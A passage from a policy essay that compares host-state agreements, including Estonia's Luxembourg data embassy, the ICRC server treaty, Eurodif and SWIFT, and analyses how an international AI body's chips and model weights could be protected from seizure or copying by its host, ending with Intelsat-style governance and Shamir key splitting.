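- Article 4 requires Luxembourg to protect the space as well as it protects its own. The commentary mentions NATO standards for physical security.
- Article 5 gives the equipment and software licences immunity from every form of legal process.
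- Article 6 treats all the stored data as Estonia's archives, which are inviolable. Estonia may use encryption, and Luxembourg may not restrict or censor its communications. If the lines fail, the site gets the same priority as an embassy.
- Article 7 forbids uses that conflict with the agreement's purpose or with international law.
- Article 8 sends disputes to three arbitrators, and the president of the International Court of Justice can fill any seat still empty after three months.
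- Article 10 lets either side end the agreement with two years' notice.

The word "embassy" is misleading, since the government's commentary states that the centre is not legally one. The treaty doesn't make the site Estonian territory or put it under Estonian jurisdiction, although Estonia's chief information officer told Euronews (2019) that it was "our territory, our jurisdiction". Luxembourg's law still applies where international and EU law leave gaps, and the treaty grants no immunity to any person. The treaty also has no separate promise of electricity, so Estonia has to rely on the duty to keep the space in working condition.

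Article 10 also allows Luxembourg to hand over the data and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative after the treaty ends. If nobody can tell who that is, Luxembourg must protect them like its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia appears. Most host agreements don't cover this emergency, which could arise if another country occupied Estonia and the Estonian government had to flee. Luxembourg would still have to decide which government was the legal one. An AI body might need a similar rule in case its members split.

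Estonia hasn't had to rely on the site in an emergency, and Luxembourg isn't known to have tried to enter it. Monaco opened a similar "e-embassy" there in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. Both guests are small states on friendly terms with their host, which may explain the good record better than the treaties do.

### The Red Cross agreement on servers, data and networks

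The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took several clauses from Estonia's agreement and added others in its own agreement with Luxembourg, which took effect in September 2023. The ICRC visits prisoners and helps trace missing people in wars. It began in 1863 as a private association under Swiss law, but more than 110 states now grant it privileges like those of an international organization. Raab-Gray and Marelli (2025) explain the Luxembourg agreement in *Inviolability in the digital era*. Both work for the ICRC, so they naturally prefer broad readings of its protection.

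The rules on servers cover commercial data centres as well as government ones. Article 5bis makes the part of a data centre that the ICRC uses inviolable, though consent to entry is presumed in an emergency, as in Estonia's treaty. Article 5quater makes the equipment there immune from legal process, even if the ICRC only rents it. The definition of equipment is unusually detailed and includes routers, cabling, power distribution units and virtual private networks. Under article 5ter, Luxembourg must guard any space it provides as well as it guards its own data centres, but it makes no such promise for commercial space.

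Article 6 treats all data that the ICRC owns, uses or holds as archives, wherever the data is. Raab-Gray and Marelli think this includes metadata and files on a cloud company's servers, as long as the ICRC keeps some control over them. They are more cautious about whether a data centre counts as premises. A room with servers reserved for one organization might count, but a cloud service that mixes many customers' files probably would not. This matters for an organization whose treaty protects its premises but has no clause on data centres.

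Article 16bis also stops Luxembourg from forcing a contractor's staff to reveal what they learned while working for the ICRC, and Article 9 lets the ICRC apply its own data protection rules instead of the EU's.

Articles 4 and 6 forbid Luxembourg to interfere "by cyber means", and article 7 protects data in transit from interception. This wording would settle the question that arose when American agencies reportedly tapped the UN's internet traffic outside its building.

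Article 10 deals with requests from other governments. The United States, Britain and Australia have passed laws that support agreements under which one country can order technology companies in another to hand over customers' data. The company may have to keep the order secret, so the ICRC might never learn of it. Luxembourg has therefore promised to exclude ICRC data from any such agreement it makes. But this promise doesn't bind the United States, so it wouldn't stop US authorities from demanding ICRC data held by an American cloud company.

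Article 11 requires Luxembourg to share what it knows about cyberattacks that could affect the ICRC's systems, under a procedure to be set in a later agreement. The article doesn't explicitly require Luxembourg to stop an attack. Raab-Gray and Marelli explain that the ICRC needs the host's help but would look less neutral if it relied too much on the host. An AI body would have the same problem, since the intelligence service best able to protect its computers might also be the one best placed to spy on them.

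The ICRC had good reason to want such terms, because in January 2022, months before it signed, it discovered that hackers had accessed the personal data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people. No known crisis has tested the agreement. It could help the ICRC if Luxembourg broke its terms, but it gives no direct protection against hackers.

### Iran's share in a French uranium plant

Iran learned in the 1980s that paying for a plant on another country's soil doesn't guarantee a share of its output. France and four other European countries set up a company called Eurodif in 1973 to enrich uranium at Tricastin, in southern France. Sweden soon left, and in 1975 Iran acquired a stake of about 10 per cent through a joint company with France. The shah's government also lent $1 billion for the plant and expected a tenth of the uranium it enriched.

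After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cut back the nuclear programme and stopped meeting its commitments to Eurodif. Eurodif asked the French courts to freeze the repayment of Iran's loan. An appeal court lifted the freeze because Iran, as a state, had immunity. In March 1984 France's highest civil court overturned that ruling and held that immunity need not cover assets used for the commercial activity behind the claim.

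Iran later revived its nuclear plans and asked for enriched uranium, but France refused. Under a 1991 settlement, France repaid the loan with interest and Iran kept its stake but had no right to the uranium. The plant closed in 2012 without having supplied Iran.

France had a reasonable legal argument, because Iran had broken its commitments first. But Iran had very little leverage, because the plant, the uranium and the courts were all in France. Iran held a minority stake and was owed a debt that French judges could freeze. Members of an AI body would be in a similar position if they paid for a data centre that the host or a local company owned. They would need a right to use the computers or receive copies of the models, and a way to enforce that right outside the host's courts.

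The reserve in Kazakhstan avoids part of this problem because the IAEA owns the fuel. Russia keeps a larger reserve of 120 tonnes at Angarsk in Siberia, but according to VOA it owns and operates that reserve itself, so a buyer has to trust the host much more. In June 2026 RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* reported that Kazakhstan had come up as a possible custodian of Iran's uranium. That stockpile would put much more strain on a host agreement than the present reserve does, because several governments would care a great deal about who controlled it.

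### The copy of SWIFT's data in Virginia

SWIFT is a Belgian company, owned by its member banks, that carries payment messages between them. It used to keep copies of these messages at centres in the Netherlands and Virginia, so that either could take over if the other failed. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT in the United States to search for terrorists' money. SWIFT had no treaty immunity. It complied but negotiated limits on the searches.

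Because the Virginia centre had copies of everything, the American subpoenas could reach even the record of a payment from a bank in Madrid to one in Milan. American newspapers revealed this in June 2006. Belgium's privacy commission concluded that September that SWIFT had broken European privacy rules by complying with the subpoenas, though it cleared the company two years later.

At the end of 2009 SWIFT opened a centre in Switzerland and stopped sending messages between European banks to Virginia. The United States could no longer obtain those messages by subpoena, but it negotiated an agreement with the EU that took effect in August 2010 and lets the Treasury request data held in the EU. Europol must first check that each request meets the agreement's conditions.

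Moving the data therefore gave European governments a say in the terms of access, but it didn't stop the Americans from getting access. The case also shows a danger in keeping backups abroad. A second copy of an AI model would protect its owners if the first host cut off the power, but it would give another government a chance to seize the model. The second site would need immunity at least as strong as the first site's.

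### Proposals for digital embassies

Estonia's data embassy was designed mainly for backups. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) uses the term "digital embassy" more broadly, for an arrangement in which a state could run live public services or AI systems on computers in another country. Supporters say this would let states that can't afford enough computing power at home use it abroad without giving up control.

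At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, argued for digital embassies on the grounds that a country can't import another country's water supply or power grid, but can put its data centre where water and power are plentiful. Swiss State Secretary Alexandre Fasel presented Switzerland as a host. He compared a common framework to the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations because it would save each pair of governments from starting from scratch (Digital Watch, *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI*, 2026).

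The Forum and the consulting firm Bain published their framework on 11 May as non-binding guidance for negotiators. As ComplexDiscovery describes it, every request by the host or an outsider for access to the data should go into a log that an independent body, such as a joint commission, can review. The guest state should be able to use strong encryption and should have a documented plan for moving out. The framework also covers the possibility that a host will want the computing power for itself when demand rises, which the Luxembourg agreements don't address directly. It proposes protecting the guest's access for a limited time.

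A host's good behaviour wouldn't protect a data embassy from a third country's sanctions. Lawyers writing for Bloomberg Law warn that if the guest state is under a broad American embargo, companies serving its data embassy could break American law even if the host isn't under one. The International Criminal Court found that it had the same weakness in The Hague.

The Tony Blair Institute wants governments to rehearse for cyberattacks, sanctions and war before they rely on these arrangements. That seems right, because the existing agreements have hardly been tested. Kazakhstan received the uranium, Italy let the weather centre install its computers, and Luxembourg has hosted its guests' servers. No host is known to have tried to seize any of these assets, no arbitrator has had to enforce the agreements, and no owner has had to remove its property during a dispute. Ukraine did move government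 data abroad while under attack in 2022, but it relied largely on emergency help from technology companies, not on a data embassy treaty.

The institute also notes that drones and other weapons have recently damaged data centres in the Middle East, where two governments want to attract foreign data. Even a host that keeps its promises of inviolability may be unable to prevent such attacks.

Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that lets foreign states apply their own laws to approved cloud services there. Saudi Arabia proposed something broader in April 2025 with its draft Global AI Hub Law, which describes three kinds of hub:

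- a private hub, which would operate only under the guest country's laws
- an extended hub, where an operator would run computing under the guest country's laws for itself or its users
- a virtual hub, where a service provider would host customers' data and computing under the law of a foreign state the customer chose.

A private hub is fairly close to Estonia's arrangement, while a virtual hub is closer to an ordinary cloud service governed by foreign law. Saudi Arabia would still have to work out immunities, disputes and emergency powers with each guest country. Public consultation on the draft closed on 14 May 2025, and a year later the draft had not become law.

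## What the rules would protect if an AI body's compute and weights sat in one state

Governments have set up international AI bodies in Shanghai and The Hague, but both do office work. A body that trained its own models would keep much more in its host country, including the chips and the model weights. The host agreement in The Hague is the best available starting point for such a body because it is fairly recent and already applies to an AI organization. On paper, it protects the organization's own machines and data quite well, but it does much less about suppliers and secret copying.

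### The new organization in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The agreement describes it as an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered there, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries joined soon afterwards. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an article by a European standards project in China, lists the 37 members. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States, India, Japan or any EU country.

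China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first founding member to approve it, and the organization, which had 38 founding members by then, was still preparing for full operation, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

The agreement covers subjects including the organization's aims, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. Neither CCTV nor the foreign ministry mentions immunities or a headquarters agreement. The organization would need another source for such terms, because it isn't part of the UN and the General Convention doesn't cover it. Founding treaties often leave the details to a later agreement with the host, and China already has one with the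 New Development Bank, which is also in Shanghai. Members have particular reason to examine how disputes would be settled, because China rejected the General Convention's clause making court opinions decisive when it joined.

The organization's planned work requires little protection for machines. It will train people, match countries that need AI services with those that can supply them, and support the UN's work on AI governance. Under the functional standard, these tasks justify immunity for an office and its files. But SESEC reports that the organization's council can create subsidiary bodies, so it might later create one to run shared computers. SESEC also notes that most members have limited technical capabilities. They would probably depend on China for chips, engineers and cloud services as well as the site, so they would find it hard to object if China broke its promises as host.

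### The UN's AI centre in The Hague

The UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute has a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in The Hague. Its host agreement took effect when it was signed on 7 September 2017, and the Dutch treaty database records no termination (Verdragenbank's *Host State Agreement* (2017)). The full text is in Tractatenblad's *Gastlandverdrag tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Verenigde Naties* (2017).

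Article 5 applies the General Convention to the centre and its archives, and the rest of the agreement adds to that protection. The Netherlands can't end the agreement alone. The agreement ends if both sides agree, if the centre leaves the country, or when the centre completes its mandate.

The arbitration clause is much better than the one in New York. If three months of talks fail, either side can demand a tribunal. The president of the International Court of Justice can fill a seat that a party leaves empty for 30 days, and can choose the chair if the two arbitrators haven't done so within 15 days. A host that delayed at every step could therefore hold up the tribunal for about four and a half months, plus the time the president took to make the appointments. The award is final and binding. The clause doesn't mention interim orders, but the tribunal sets its own procedures and could probably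 issue them.

Some of the agreement's omissions make sense for a small research office but would hurt a large laboratory. It has no clause on contractors, and its article on entry covers officials, experts on mission and interns, but not delegates or inspectors from member states. Article 25 requires the centre to cooperate on security, taking account of the host's "public order and national security interests". Inviolability would still apply, but a host that wanted to know what a dangerous model could do would cite this requirement.

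### Where a shared laboratory would put its computers

Proposals for a jointly owned AI laboratory have focused more on its powers and membership than on its location. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The same year, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho and colleagues discussed an AI Safety Project that would give safety researchers compute and access to advanced models, modelled partly on CERN and ITER. The European Commission's "CERN for AI" is more specific about location, since it would use several sites.

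Using one campus has practical advantages. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, which is easier over short distances, and one site is easier to guard than several. But a single campus also leaves one government in control of the surrounding roads, cables and power lines.

Suppose an AI body has 100,000 chips and the only copies of its weights on one campus. Its members have given it the General Convention's protections by treaty, and its host agreement copies the centre's agreement in The Hague, with the name changed.

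### Who owns the weights and the chips

The General Convention protects the UN's property "wherever located and by whomsoever held". Under the same wording, the host couldn't lawfully seize weights that the AI body owns, even from a contractor's server. The body would need a contract that makes its ownership clear. Copyright law may not cover weights, because a training process rather than a human author produces them, and a contractor that trained the model might claim them as its own trade secret.

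The Convention's words "by whomsoever held" protect property the body owns, even when someone else holds it. They don't protect rented chips, even when the body holds them, because the chips belong to the company that rents them out.

The Hague agreement partly closes this gap. Its definition of property includes things "held or administered by the Centre" in the Netherlands for its work. If the AI body rented servers and ran them itself, it could argue that it held or administered them. Its argument would be much weaker for a cloud service, where the company runs the machines and the customer only sends them work.

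| What the body uses | General Convention wording | Hague wording |
|---|---|---|
| Its own weights on its own servers | Protected | Protected |
| Its own weights on a contractor's servers | Protected | Protected |
| Rented chips that it runs itself | Probably not protected | Probably protected |
| Chips that a cloud company runs for it | Not protected | Probably not protected |

If the rules protected the weights but not the machines that hold them, the body could still lose the use of those machines. If the cloud company went bankrupt, a court could let its creditors take the servers, and the body would have to get its files off them first. A government could also order the company to give government agencies priority. The US Defense Production Act, for example, lets the president require companies to fill certain government contracts before other customers' orders. Such an order would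 take away the body's computing power without seizing anything the body owned.

Some agreements have better wording for equipment that an organization uses but does not own. The Red Cross agreement with Luxembourg expressly covers rented equipment. A February 2017 agreement between the UN and Benin on a supply route for the peacekeeping mission in Mali, printed in a UN legal yearbook, extends the Convention's property rules to participating states' assets "used in connection with" the mission. An AI body could use the same words for chips that a member lends it, and add chips that it rents from a company.

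### Refusing visas to the engineers

Under the Hague agreement, the AI body's staff would have a fairly strong right to enter the country. Article 18 exempts officials from immigration restrictions, and Article 28 requires the host to issue any visas free and "as promptly as possible". Experts on mission have to rely mainly on Article 28, which sets no deadline.

The engineers most likely to have trouble entering the country are those employed by outside companies. A large data centre needs technicians from the companies that made its chips and cooling equipment, and the agreement gives them no right of entry. The Benin agreement promises contractors freedom to enter and leave, and any visas or permits they need within three days of a request, because a peacekeeping supply route depends on them.

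The closest precedent is the American refusal to admit delegates and experts to UN meetings. The body could take a visa refusal to arbitration, but a ruling on one visa would probably take most of a year. It would do better to seek a general ruling on what the visa clause requires.

Most of the harm from a delayed visa is reversible, since an engineer who arrives in June can do much of the work planned for March. Safety inspections are an exception. If the host kept out a member state's inspector until the body had trained and released a model, a later visa couldn't restore that member's chance to object.

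### Entering the campus

Article 6 makes the premises inviolable, and officials may enter only with the consent of the head of the AI body or someone the head has named. The host may presume consent if it reasonably believes an emergency has happened or is about to happen and it can't contact either person in time.

A data centre gives the host more plausible emergencies to cite than an office does, because it has large batteries, high-voltage equipment and cooling systems that can leak. The host may also control the telephone network, so it could cut the lines and then truthfully report that nobody had answered. The body could require the host to try a satellite phone and an office in another country before presuming consent to enter.

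Israel's entry into UNRWA's East Jerusalem compound is the closest precedent for an open breach, and Slovenia's search of its central bank is closer to what a law-abiding host might do with a court order. In both cases, officials took computers or data. An arbitral tribunal could order the AI body's host to return machines, but the body still wouldn't know what the officials had copied or changed. It would have to treat every server they had reached as unsafe, and it might need to check the basic software on thousands of machines and replace some before it could trust the campus again.

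### Compelling staff and contractors

A host can order someone who works at the site to help it without entering the site itself. Officials who are local citizens keep their immunity for official acts under Article 18. The host also may not take measures against them that affect "the free and independent performance" of their work, which would clearly rule out ordering them to hand over a password. Locally hired workers on hourly rates have immunity for official acts but lack this second protection, and interns have no immunity.

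The agreement leaves contractors' employees fully subject to local law, and many governments have broad powers to demand help. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to cooperate with intelligence work. In 2024 Congress expanded the range of companies that the US government can order to help it collect foreigners' communications to include some businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. That law covers communications, not model weights, but it shows that a government can force a landlord or maintenance company to help it gather intelligence.

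The host state could order the AI body's contractors to give it access to the body's data. The best precedent is AT&T's reported help in tapping the UN's internet traffic. The Red Cross agreement with Luxembourg bars such orders to contractors' staff. Without a similar clause, the AI body would have to rely on its rights over its archives and property, and it might never learn that it had a claim, because such orders are often secret. The body could change a stolen password in minutes, but that wouldn't undo any copying already done with it.

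### Cutting the power or the network

Article 9 covers electricity, water and "any means of communication". If a service fails or seems about to fail, the host must give the centre the same priority as its own essential agencies and take steps so that the centre's work "is not prejudiced". This wording is better for an AI body than New York's promise about "similar needs", because the body could argue that its whole campus gets the same priority as a ministry, however much power the campus uses. In a shortage, though, a host would probably keep its hospitals running first, and most people would agree with that choice.

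Israel's ban on electricity and water for UNRWA's facilities is the clearest case of deliberate pressure, while CERN's early shutdown in 2022 is a better guide to a real shortage. Arbitration would be too slow in either case, so the AI body would have to rely on generators. These could keep cooling and storage running, but using them to continue training would be expensive.

The body could recover from a brief cutoff quite easily. Developers save a model's state regularly during training, so the body could restart from the last save and lose only the work done since then. The main loss would be time. If an hour's use of one chip is worth $2, then 100,000 idle chips waste $4.8 million a day. A cutoff that lasted for months could also erase the body's lead over private laboratories, which a tribunal couldn't restore.

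If the host cut the network instead, training could continue, since training on one campus doesn't need an outside connection, but members abroad could no longer use the models or monitor what was happening. A host that planned to seize the campus might well begin by disconnecting it.

### Applying AI law and export controls

The AI body's legal position would be strongest in a dispute over local AI law. Dutch law normally applies at the centre in The Hague, but under Article 8 it does not apply on the premises to the extent that it conflicts with UN rules the centre needs for its work. If the two sides disagree about whether there is a conflict, the UN's rule stands until arbitrators decide. An AI body with the same clause could adopt its own rules on safety testing and keep following them during a dispute with the host.

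The members might not want the AI body to have so much freedom. They could instead put it under outside safety regulation, as ITER's treaty does with its reactor, though the host needn't be the only regulator.

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or technical data leave a country. American controls continue to apply to American chips after their first sale, and they also cover some foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. The United States has used export controls since October 2022 to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a broader rule, later withdrawn by the Trump administration, that would also have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models. Under that rule, an AI body in the United States might have needed an American licence to send its own weights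 to another member.

The Hague agreement protects the centre well against the host's own controls. Article 16 exempts it from all restrictions on imports and exports of "articles" for official use. A chip is plainly an article. Model weights sent over a network fit the word less easily, but Article 11 also exempts the centre's assets from "restrictions, regulations, controls or moratoria of any nature" as far as its functions require. An AI body's agreement should mention weights by name to avoid a dispute over whether they are covered.

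These promises bind only the host. If the campus were in the Netherlands and its chips came from an American company, the United States could still refuse an export licence without breaching the Dutch agreement. American sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court worked in much the same way. The best remedy would be for the founding treaty to require every member to license the chips, software and spare parts the body needs, although this would help only if the supplier's government joined. Even then, a late licence would delay the body's work by months, and it couldn't make up the lost time.

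### Copying the weights in secret

A host that secretly copied an AI body's weights would probably violate Articles 11, 12 and 13. Article 11 bans searches of the centre's property and any other interference with it. Article 12 makes the centre's archives inviolable, including documents "in whatever form". Article 13 makes its communications inviolable and lets it use codes and ciphers.

The arithmetic explains why the clauses offer so little comfort. A recent Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, as a headline in MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) notes. Parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights. K3 is an open model, so nobody needs to steal it, but a secret model of the same size would take very little time to copy:

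- At one byte for each parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, or 22.4 trillion bits.
- A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second moves 10 billion bits a second.
- Dividing the first figure by the second gives 2,240 seconds, or about 37 minutes.

At two bytes per parameter, the copy would take about 75 minutes. The body could limit how fast data leaves the campus, which would help against a hacker abroad. At 10 megabits a second, for example, the same copy would take about 26 days. But the limit wouldn't stop someone who walked out with a few storage drives.

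The thief would need few chips to use the copy. An Nvidia H200, an AI chip from 2024, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 20 of them would have just enough to hold the model, and three or four standard eight-chip servers could run it.

The body couldn't move its chips nearly so fast. At eight to a server, 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers, each weighing about 130 kilograms and using roughly 10 kilowatts. The host would have to let more than 1,600 tonnes of equipment leave, and the new site would need 125 megawatts of spare power, slightly more than CERN's collider was designed to use.

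The closest precedents for a host copying the weights are Crypto AG's rigged encryption machines and American spying on UN communications. The UN got only an assurance about the future in response to the spying. An AI body could bring a claim only if it discovered the copying and could show who did it, and even a complete victory wouldn't undo the copying. Its only real remedy would be to train a better model and protect it properly.

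### Requisition in an emergency

Requisition means that a government takes or uses property for a public need, usually with a promise to pay. Article 11 of the Hague agreement explicitly forbids it, whether the order comes from ministers, officials, judges or parliament, and makes no exception for war.

A host might plead necessity, a defence in the general law of state responsibility. It can excuse a breach that was the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent danger, provided the breach did not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which the obligation was owed. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that the plea exists but rejected it when Hungary used it to justify abandoning a dam project. A host might have a respectable case if it took over a campus to stop a cyberattack already under way, but it would have a poor one if it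 wanted the chips for use in a war.

The American requisition of ships in the First World War is a closer historical parallel than any dispute over a headquarters. In August 1917, a few months after entering the war, the United States requisitioned large ships under construction in American yards, including some that Norwegians had contracts to buy. Norway took the case to arbitration, and in October 1922 a tribunal in The Hague ordered the United States to pay about $12 million. An AI body would start from a better legal position than the Norwegians, who had no treaty immunity. But if its host seized the compute and weights during a war, the body would probably also receive money several years after the war ended.

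Even if the host returned the chips, worn but usable, it couldn't give back the months of computing time or undo whatever it had done with the models. It would also have had ample opportunity to copy the weights before it left.

### When a breach would pay

A host that considers only its own advantage will keep its promises as long as it expects to lose more than it gains by breaking them. Openly seizing the chips or the model would benefit the host if it could then use them in ways the other members wouldn't allow. But it would lose the income and status of hosting, and the other members might punish it. In deciding whether to copy the model secretly, the host would multiply these losses by the chance of being caught.

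Suppose that losing the body and being punished by its members would cost a host $20 billion, and that the host thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of being caught if it secretly copies the weights. The expected cost of copying is then $2 billion. If an illegal copy is worth $5 billion to the host, it has a reason to copy in secret but not to seize the campus openly. These figures are invented, but a real host would also need less incentive to copy the weights than to seize the campus, because it could deny copying but not sending in soldiers.

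A host's gain from a breach also grows as the body's models improve. The penalties may stay much as they were at signing, when the body had only an empty site or a modest first model. If the value of a breach began at $1 billion and doubled every year, secret copying would break even after one year, and open seizure would become profitable during the fifth. The agreement would be weakest when the body had most to protect. UNRWA's schools and the weather centre's forecasts don't have this problem, because they don't become much more valuable to a host each year.

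As a member, the host would probably have lawful access to the models, so breaking the rules would gain it only what that access didn't allow, such as secret military use or the power to shut others out. A stolen model would also lose value as rivals caught up, and a host whose own companies had models almost as good would gain little from stealing one.

Governments also don't weigh the consequences every time they could gain by breaking a rule. Most keep most of their treaties, partly because their own lawyers and officials treat the rules as binding and partly because they want other governments to keep theirs. Switzerland doesn't search the offices of international organizations in Geneva whenever it might learn something useful. This habit is some reason to expect restraint, but it developed around organizations whose property was rarely valuable enough to risk a serious crisis over.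 A government that believed a model would decide a war might break the rules despite the habit and the consequences.

### Whether the partners could punish the host

The best reply is that partners could retaliate severely against a breach. They could withdraw their engineers, stop paying, impose tariffs and refuse to sell the host any more chips. The last threat is unusually strong because few places can make the most advanced chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs many of them, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan using machines from the Dutch company ASML. If a host outside this supply chain seized a campus, it might be unable to replace the hardware.

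Governments already use chip sales as leverage. According to a 2026 headline in MITSMR Middle East, the United States relaxed its limits on AI chips for the United Arab Emirates after receiving support in the Iran conflict. Washington can also threaten to withhold chips from a host that breaks its commitments. The Emirati case is less reassuring for the other members, though, because the reward apparently had nothing to do with how anyone treated an international organization. A chip supplier could use the same threat to make the host spy for it.

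Withholding chips from the host would also work slowly. The chips on a seized campus would keep running for years, and a stolen model can run on only a few dozen. A ban would therefore mostly limit the models the host could train later. That would matter a great deal to a government that wanted to develop AI over the long term, but much less to one that wanted a particular model for a war it was already fighting.

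How well the threat of a chip ban works depends mainly on the host. Switzerland or Kazakhstan would have to take it seriously. China has lived under American chip controls since 2022 and has built up its own chip industry in response, so a further ban would deter it less. The United States controls much of the supply chain, and its partners would have trouble withholding chips that it designs and licenses. They could still restrict chips from Taiwanese factories or exports of Dutch chipmaking machines, but only if the Taiwanese or Dutch government was willing to quarrel with a country it relies on for defence.

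## Ways to weaken a host's hold on compute and weights

Penalties may not deter a host that expects to gain more from stealing a model than it would lose. The members of an AI body could also arrange the body's machines, keys and money so that the host gains less from a breach. Governments considered the same idea for nuclear plants in 1946.

### Spreading dangerous plants among states

The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own the world's dangerous nuclear plants. A US State Department committee under Dean Acheson submitted the report in March 1946, when the United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons and its main plants were at Hanford and Oak Ridge.

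The committee did not expect the authority to defend a plant against its host country, since a UN guard would be "little more than a token". Instead, the charter would spread plants and stockpiles among states, so if a government seized the local ones, its rivals would have similar plants at home. Strategy, rather than demand for electricity, would determine which countries got the plants that made bomb material. The authority would also keep stockpiles small and, where practical, in a form unsuitable for bombs. A seizure would be an obvious warning, and the government responsible would need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war.

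Nobody tested the idea. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the UN, changed its terms, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

The logic works fairly well for chips. If an AI body divided 100,000 chips equally among five countries, a host that seized its site would get 20,000 and the other members would still have 80,000. But a host with large data centres of its own could add the seized chips to those. The 1946 plan avoided this problem because no government would have kept dangerous plants of its own. An AI body would need similar limits on training outside its own sites.

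An AI body has good reason to spread its chips across several countries, but much less reason to spread usable copies of its weights. A stolen model is useful the same day, so the other members wouldn't get a year's warning. If sites in five countries each kept a usable copy, five governments could steal the weights instead of one.

The body could train models at one site and run the finished models at many. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests this for a US-led project, and adds that the project could later sell or transfer its training chips to licensed organizations in the participating states. That would gradually spread the compute, but the newest chips would still be at the training site.

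### A plan modelled on Intelsat

In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill combined scattered data centres with technical locks in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. His model was Intelsat, an organization that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite communications system. The main terms are:

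- **Members:** The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, and large companies could buy in later.
- **Votes:** The United States would have 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries "in good standing" would get 10 per cent, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Votes follow equity, but companies get none.
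- **Decisions:** A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.
- **Training:** Members would not train models with more than 10^27 calculations without the body's approval. The body would hire one or more companies to train its own models, using perhaps three to ten times as much compute as they otherwise would.
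- **Data centres:** Half would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founders would have access to off switches.
- **Weights:** The body would encrypt its weights and give each founder a part. Decrypting them would take the agreement of two thirds of the founders.
- **Outsiders:** Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap, restricted access and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. Other countries would lose AI-related trade.

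MacAskill wants the switches and the encryption to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists. The founders' separate consent matters just as much. The United States would need only about another 15 per cent of the votes to reach two thirds, and it could in principle get them from later investors, but the consent rule means that five other founders would also have to agree.

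But the plain-English treaty attached to the plan omits most of these protections, including switches, encrypted weights and arbitration. It requires only two thirds of the votes on major decisions. It places half the compute outside the United States, but one country could host that entire half. MacAskill calls the note work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. Even so, a real treaty would have to include the protections, since a host could ignore anything left in an explanatory note.

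Intelsat offers some evidence that a dominant state will accept limits on its votes. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes but needed a further 12.5 per cent from other members for important decisions. Agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent. The United States could have built the system alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries' consent for ground stations. Intelsat is a weaker precedent for preventing seizure, because its satellites were in orbit, where no host's police could reach them.

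### Splitting a key among five members

An encrypted file is useless without its key, a long secret number. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to split the key into shares so that any set of shares of a chosen size can rebuild it, while a smaller set reveals nothing about it.

Suppose an AI body has five members and wants any three to be able to decrypt its weights. It hides the key at one point on a curve and gives each member a different point. Three points are enough to fix a curve of this type, and two are not. With a toy key of 42, the curve could be:

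f(x) = 42 + 5x + 3x²

The key is the value at x = 0. The members get the values at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 50, 64, 84, 110 and 142.

The members with 50, 64 and 84 can work backwards to the key. The gaps between their numbers are 14 and 20, so the gap grows by 6 at each step. The gap before 14 must therefore be 8, which makes the key 50 minus 8, or 42. Two members with only 50 and 64 can't find the key because they don't know how fast the gap grows. Any other three shares also work, though the arithmetic takes longer. Real systems use enormous numbers and a kind of remainder arithmetic, which ensures that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

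The host holds one of five shares of the decryption key, so it can't decrypt the weights alone. If two members lose their shares or refuse to cooperate, the other three can still decrypt the weights, even if the host is one of the two. But any three members can also do this against the wishes of the others, so a host can decrypt the weights if it has two close allies or if its spies have stolen two other shares.

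Requiring all five shares would prevent this, but it would give each member a veto, which Shamir warned could paralyse the group. An accident could also paralyse it. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that an international association of cryptographers had to void its own election in 2025 because all three trustees' keys were needed to decrypt the result and one trustee had lost his. For the new election, any two of the three keys would be enough.

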